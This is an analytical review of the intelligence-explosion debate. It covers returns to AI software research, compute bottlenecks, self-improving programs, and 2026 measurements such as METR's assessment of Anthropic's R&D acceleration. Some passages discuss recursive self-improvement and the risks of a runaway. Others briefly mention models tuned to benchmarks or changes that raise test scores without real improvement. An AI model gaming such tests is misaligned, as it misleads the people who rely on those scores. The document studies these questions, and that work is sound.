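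Yudkowsky believes that human science gains remarkably little from additional scientists, though he admits that the sociology of science is not his field. He attributes much of this to people's long schooling, slow communication and bureaucracies, most of which AI systems could avoid. Another possible reason, which would also affect AI systems, is that each discovery depends on the one before, so a thousand researchers may all have to wait for the same result. In the most pessimistic scenario Yudkowsky describes, millions of copies of John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone and each further advance takes exponentially more work.

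The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, doubts that individual intelligence explains much of human achievement, and mentions the prodigy William James Sidis, whose life he calls rather sad. But he accepts that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Progress in AI research could therefore accelerate without any individually brilliant system.

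Speed is different from both numbers and ability. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster can do as much thinking in a year as a thousand copies working at normal speed, but can also use each result in the next step. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If designers run on computers and need two years of their own working time to double the speed of those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Chalmers then imagines that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, which would take just under four years, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

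Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, took up this distinction between speed and ability in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. He considered a society of minds that exists entirely inside computers. If all the computers speed up together, the inhabitants notice nothing, because everything around them speeds up as well. People outside see discoveries arrive ever faster and may call it an explosion of intelligence, although no inhabitant has become any cleverer. The difference may matter little to the people outside at first, since a century of competent research in a month would transform their world either way. But it matters for how far the process can go, because greater ability may lead to discoveries that competent researchers would never have made, however fast they worked.

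Faster thinking also speeds up research only where thinking time is the main constraint. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that scientists' time limits their work more than access to instruments does. In astronomy and high-energy physics, by contrast, scientists schedule every minute of the equipment's time. AI research resembles these fields when a training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. In that kind of research, an abler researcher has an advantage over both a faster one and a thousand copies, because good judgement about which experiment to run saves time on the equipment. Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

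### Whether intelligence is one quantity

So far, better researchers have also been more capable in general. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published version does define them, but by comparing amounts of intelligence, so it still assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared.

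Chalmers offers a version that makes no such assumption. It needs a capacity, G, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more G. It also needs a capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G could be programming ability and H a kind of scientific reasoning. If G grows by 10 per cent per generation, it increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, H increases a hundredfold in 73 generations. This version is an improvement because researchers can test programming ability, but it needs separate evidence for each H that it rises with G. As Chalmers says, a capacity for calculation may rise with intelligence much more reliably than a capacity for wisdom. A researcher who is better at programming might be no better than any of the thousand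 copies at choosing a research question.

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a more radical objection in a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. All known intelligent systems are specialised, he wrote, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Human intelligence also depends on its setting, since children who grow up without human company never acquire language or normal human abilities.

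In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that the no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those in worlds without any regularity, whereas real problems come from a world full of patterns. He illustrates this with a possibly biased coin. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession: after M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. With enough throws, this predictor does well on any coin that has a constant bias. A human can also notice that the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, and then predict every throw.

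These predictors can be roughly ordered from less to more general, and the example answers the appeal to the theorem. People can likewise work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, while an octopus cannot. But these examples do not show that a single number can measure generality, or that a more general system would be better at AI research by a predictable amount.

A weaker version of Chollet's point about setting still holds. A brilliant researcher without chips, data or colleagues may achieve less than a competent one who has all three, though the thousand copies would have one another as colleagues. Yudkowsky replies that nobody in his camp supposed that intelligence could work without an environment. He also denies that it matters whether a group or an individual does the thinking, if the result looks equally coherent and purposeful from outside. He answers the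 argument about dependence on human culture with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself and far surpassed human players in three days, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. A machine can therefore sometimes do without knowledge that people took centuries to build up. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games cheaply. A new idea in AI research may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

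### Self-improvement in the past

Chollet's other objection is that recursive self-improvement, though real, is not usually explosive. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agrees that people can speed up any process of problem-solving, but says that no system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example is science, where researchers have long used their discoveries to make better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries, yet he believes progress has stayed roughly linear.

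Barak disagrees about the facts. He thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use it to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which physicists then use to run simulations. Such disagreements are hard to settle because there is no accepted unit of scientific progress. The number of published papers has grown exponentially, but progress may well look linear when measured by how much each decade changed physics.

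In 2013 Yudkowsky judged that real scientific progress had been roughly constant for decades although the number of scientists had greatly increased. Chollet holds a similar view, but the two draw different conclusions from it. Chollet regards science as a self-improving system and takes its history as a guide to what AI will do. Yudkowsky argues that the self-improvement loop in science was never complete. Agriculture, printing and computers all made people more productive, but no invention let scientists enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic methods by which they think. An AI system could make changes of that kind to itself.

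If Yudkowsky is right, the history of science resembles the thousand copies, in that researchers became more numerous and better equipped but had much the same innate ability. That history is then weak evidence about what happens when ability itself rises. But Chollet's mechanism does not depend on the human brain staying fixed, because an abler AI researcher could still have to wait for data or experiments. His argument would therefore be weaker as a historical law but keep some force as a warning that progress also depends on inputs other than ability.

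### Whether a system must be able to represent itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) add a condition that neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky required. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, they propose that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can represent and simulate itself well enough. Below that threshold, they expect errors to accumulate and progress to level off. They take the idea from von Neumann, who noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living creatures reproduce and evolve into more complex ones. He concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity above which machines could build others at least as complex as themselves.

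Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine contains a description of the machine. A constructor follows the description to build a new machine, a copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller gives the duplicate to the new machine. Because the description is copied separately, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem that for any computable procedure f that always finishes and turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as the program f(e) does. In effect, a program can have access to its own source code.

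Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a self-improving program. It simulates its own code, evaluates the result and modifies the code accordingly, producing a new program that can do the same. Each simulation runs for a limited number of steps because it might otherwise never end. The construction proves that such programs can exist, but not that they get better, which depends on how well they evaluate and modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires this design.

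Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers. The gains in one such method, Self-Refine, stopped after a few rounds, and other researchers found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection". They add that such loops may also fail because models trained on the output of earlier models can lose the variety of the original data, a problem that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

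The conjecture seems most plausible for a single program that must improve itself without outside help, and much less plausible for a laboratory. A laboratory's computers already hold the training code and every weight of the current model. Its AI researchers can run a copy, change something and measure the difference, even if no model understands its own workings. Humans built programs that beat them at chess and Go without having a complete description of their own brains. The laboratory does need a reliable test of whether a new model is better. Given such a test, a thousand copies can make up for a lack of insight by trying a thousand changes. If the test is bad, they will mostly find changes that raise the score and improve nothing else, and a more capable researcher may be the only one to notice.

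## Diminishing returns, computing power and other limits on the loop

No matter how many AI researchers a laboratory could run, they would still have to find improvements that earlier researchers had missed and test them on a limited number of chips. These limits are relevant to the third and fourth premises of the runaway claim, that the gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements and that no bottleneck stops the loop. They have little bearing on the claim about domination.

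### Ideas that become harder to find

The best-known evidence that progress gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. The economists found that, by the time of their study, keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions agriculture and drug development as other fields where steady progress has required more and more research labour.

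Thorstad treats this pattern as one of several reasons to doubt a runaway. He thinks the claim that acceleration would continue despite it needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. He also points to fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

In the chess example, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds.

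The chip figures can also support the runaway claim. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip performance doubled about twenty times, or nearly five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about the same ratio for the computation a dollar buys. So r, the number of doublings of output per doubling of cumulative research, was about 5 in a field known for getting harder. People did most of the research, and their number grew by only about 7 per cent a year, so progress did not run away. If each doubling of chip performance had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated.

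Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as staff, so the return to labour alone must have been lower. The growing difficulty is real, but the evidence comes from chips rather than AI software, and it does not settle whether r is above 1 for the software loop.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. They can measure efficiency, for instance, by how much less computing power each year's methods need to reach a fixed score. If efficiency and research input both triple every year, r is 1, which Cunningham and colleagues use as a rough value. The method assumes that both have grown at a fairly steady rate.

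Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper with the example of the paper-writing AI researcher, compared efficiency doubling times in several areas of software with the growth in research input, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started with a figure for computer vision (programs that interpret images) and adjusted it for kinds of progress other than efficiency. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production*.

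Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these figures with his own estimate, which relies mainly on the falling cost of running a model rather than training one.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
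| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others partly reflect judgement.

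Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central values to calculate how fast software would improve if AI did all the research. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years.

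The historical data may also be misleading. Laboratories were rapidly buying more chips while their software improved, and some improvements work well only on a large scale. Attributing all of this progress to software gives an estimate that is too high for a loop on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools, which makes them too low. Research input is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they acknowledge that the data are limited.

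### How far labour can replace computing power

The condition r > 1 ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments. To include them, economists use a production function, a formula for how much research effort a laboratory gets from its inputs. The most common version has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on labour L and computing power K, it is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

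The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily one input can replace the other. (Burtsev uses the same letter for something else.) If σ is high, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers contribute almost nothing until more chips arrive.

If both inputs start at 1, research effort also starts at 1. If K then stays fixed while L grows without limit, the result depends on σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches a cap of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This cap is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 0.8. When σ is 1 or above, research effort has no cap.

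| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no cap |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for the loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, a one per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort by only half a per cent, so r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find, which they consider implausible.

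A loop that runs into a cap could still have a large effect. If σ is 0.8 and λ is 1, a laboratory with unlimited AI labour would at first make a year's progress in just over three weeks, then slow down as further progress became harder. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson finds that if ρ is −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30.

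### Two estimates with opposite verdicts

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When staff become more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that can easily substitute chips for staff will use many more chips per employee. The elasticity σ in the production function is the percentage rise in computing power per employee that goes with a one per cent rise in the relative cost of staff. Their estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each for one company in one year. At that value there is no cap, and a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

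They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, so a laboratory with ten times the computing power may be able to run no more than before. The estimate fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same spending decisions led to opposite results because, over the years studied, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

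Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant fraction would not change the result, but one that varied over time would. In the second version, the assumption also implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the data contain no variation in the input that matters most. The first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way. With equal weights, that would put the cap at around 300.

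A reader of Davidson's post argued against a low σ. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, so if the two could not replace each other, one of them should already have become a severe bottleneck. Davidson found this convincing for the basic formula, but less so for the version with near-frontier experiments, because the ratio of researchers to those experiments may have changed much less.

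Better software does not automatically remove this bottleneck, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. But researchers could learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size were equally informative, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. A single gain of this kind would not change the condition for a runaway, but AI researchers who kept getting better at such predictions could keep easing the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, though it remains uncertain how reliable this is for new methods at a much larger scale.

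Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* presents evidence in the other direction, that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with an extreme model in which capability is T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but further improvements to A have no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. They also suggest that the historical pattern arose because laboratories expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that work best at scale. With a fixed stock of chips, laboratories might look for different methods.

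Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Past data cannot easily separate the effects of labour and computing power, because laboratories chose both and expanded them together. In a randomised trial, a laboratory could give some teams more staff and others more chips, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose cheaper alternatives, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

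### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even with plenty of chips, AI systems doing research might have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI cannot. Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. He objects that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

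In his model, the loop accelerates only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI labour goes into the automated tasks, while the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. A fixed AI workforce has to cover more tasks if only capability improves. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and the lower one determines whether the loop accelerates. The loop can accelerate without complete automation if the share of work left to people shrinks quickly enough.

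Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon. An AI system has a one-hour horizon if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. His estimate of the return for capability is therefore 3.45, far above the threshold, while the return for efficiency is only 1.07.

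Tadepalli also simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible input values. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

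The capability figure is the more doubtful of the two, because it assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI. A good researcher may need only an hour to decide which experiment should get a month on the laboratory's chips, yet AI might learn to do this later than many tasks that take people weeks. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so a loop that met both conditions could still be held back by the caps described above.

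### Training time, data and physical tests

A new frontier model takes about three months to train, and its improvements cannot fully enter the loop until it is ready. At that rate, a laboratory can complete at most four generations a year. The delay does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. If each of the four made software ten times better, the total improvement would be ten-thousandfold.

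Laboratories can shorten the delay in two ways. They can keep improving an existing model with further training or better tools, which takes days or weeks. They can also use part of each efficiency gain to save time. For example, if training becomes four times as efficient, a laboratory can finish a run in half the time and still put twice as much effective computing power into the model. Eth and Davidson argue that training runs and experiments could keep getting faster in this way. Each generation then gains less in ability, and Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either method can go.

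Data could also become scarce. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that surpass them. The best reply is that models can generate their own practice material wherever a computer can check the answers. This works well in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research can also be checked by computer, because an AI system can change a training method and measure the result.

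In biology, by contrast, research may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond. The need for such tests could keep the software loop from producing a superintelligence in the full sense. It could stop the loop itself only if AI research depended on the results of those tests.

Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1. Forethought estimates very roughly that software efficiency could improve by a factor of a trillion, or about 40 doublings, before reaching them. The estimate assumes that the first AI system to match the best human experts would take about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that a further 10-million-fold improvement might be possible. If the estimate is roughly right, physical limits would leave room for a very large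 explosion. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after only eight or nine doublings.

### When the software loop stalls

If a shortage of chips stopped the software loop, AI systems could still help to supply better chips or more of them. In the three loops Forethought describes, AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or builds and runs chip factories with the help of robots. Chip design here includes all the research at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (manufacturing) and ASML (manufacturing equipment). Forethought expects AI to automate chip production last and software research first, because software research needs no physical work and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it.

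| Loop | Main delay | Forethought's chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | about 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip design | many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | about 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years, to build new factories | about 80% | a hundred-thousandfold |

Forethought's estimates rise to about 75 per cent for software and chip design together and 90 per cent for all three loops, because the evidence for strong returns is better for chip design and production than for software. These are rough guesses and leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. Chip research has historically had a high r, as the Moore's law figures show. In production, if robots can make everything needed to build more robots and chips, doubling the robots doubles output, and any improvement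 in the robots pushes the return above 1. Scarce materials could lower the return, though new technology has usually more than made up for scarcity in the past.

In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software very rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Later, AI-designed chips or automated factories start a second, slower acceleration. In another scenario, the software loop is never strong enough to accelerate by itself. Progress continues at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 until all three loops are running, and eventually becomes extremely fast because the physical limits are so distant. A runaway that took years to build up would give people much more warning than one that happened entirely in software.

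Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such combinations in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They treat the fields of research as a network in which progress in one field can speed up progress in others, and the wider economy can supply more resources to all of them. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the theory puts the strengths of these connections in a matrix. The network accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue has much the same role as k, since it is the factor by which gains are eventually multiplied on each pass through the network.

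In a simplified example with only software and chips, each unit of progress in software leads to 0.7 more units in software and 0.5 in chips, while each unit in chips leads to 0.8 units in software and none in chips. Neither field could sustain its progress alone. But after a first gain of 10 units in software, the later software gains are 7, 8.9, 9.0, 9.9 and 10.5 units. The dominant eigenvalue is about 1.07, so the gains eventually grow by about 7 per cent a round.

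According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks were hard to automate. The theorem does not establish whether the real economy meets the conditions for an explosion. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research.

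AI companies can also obtain more chips without automating any factory. More capable AI brings in more revenue or investment, which pays for more computing power and data to make the next system more capable. Cunningham and colleagues say this economic loop is already operating, though investors' expectations still finance most laboratories' spending. The economic loop is slower than the software loop and depends on decisions outside the laboratory. For example, in the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

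## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. During 2026, AI systems did a growing share of the work at the largest laboratories, and several groups tried to measure how much this sped up research. Their findings are relevant only to the runaway claim.

Such a measurement may show only that a researcher gets more done with an AI system than without one. AI-attributable acceleration is a stronger finding, which means that the whole laboratory makes faster progress because of that help. Suppose that writing code takes 40 per cent of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. A job of 100 hours then takes 65, so the engineer works about one and a half times as fast, but the laboratory speeds up by less if experiments have to wait for chips. A self-sustaining loop requires still more, because each gain must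 produce another at least as large.

### The laboratories' own figures

In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that its model Mythos had made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having no AI but every technical employee fitting four hours of work, including meetings, into each hour. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

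Employees' own estimates are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

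Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* in June that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. The company conceded that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware highlighted two other results, which no one outside the company had audited. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster, and the best speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

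The training-code test is the most relevant to the loop, because faster code gets more training out of the same chips. But a computer can immediately check whether code runs faster, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks that can be checked this way.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August risk report estimated that AI had made the company's research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements in the models.

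Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate there was an acceleration factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR later read the private version and calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

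In September Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its research. According to ratings made with its own models, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Both announcements describe how a laboratory divides work between people and machines. This division doesn't measure how much faster research has become, because a laboratory that has handed over a quarter of its research may still spend most of its time waiting for the rest to be done.

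AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. If human researchers were mainly responsible for these models, the acceleration is not evidence of a self-improvement loop.

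A feedback loop can also exist but be too weak to sustain itself, a case that Cunningham and colleagues allow for. Technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause a runaway reaction.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

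The team interviewed about 15 employees. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw test scores for unreleased models and historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress had depended on growing computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast.

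METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of how the two versions differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more multi-step tasks, while Epoch's gives more weight to mathematics. He thinks this kind of coding skill matters more than mathematics for starting a feedback loop.

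Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Press accounts quote different ranges for this figure because METR gave more than one estimate.

| Acceleration | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | the same comparison with other choices of analysis |
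| 1.4 | the comparison when it includes models from all developers |
| about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks |

The 95 per cent interval reflects the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which extends lower than the interval because it allows for other reasonable choices in the analysis. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

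METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores reflect real ability poorly and 1.9 may be more accurate.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the documentation for Haiku 5.5 because it also includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate.

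A single jump in scores, perhaps from a much bigger model, would be weaker evidence for a runaway than a steeper slope, because it would raise every later score without making progress any faster afterwards. dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than in the original analysis. In both analyses, the slope since October 2025 depends on only a handful of models.

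### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, "perhaps" about 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. The same share gives about 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 for its high figure of 3.

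Employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more.

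METR considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, the fourth premise of the runaway claim holds for at least a year. But METR's picture of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result.

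METR also explained how it could be overestimating or underestimating the acceleration. The index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

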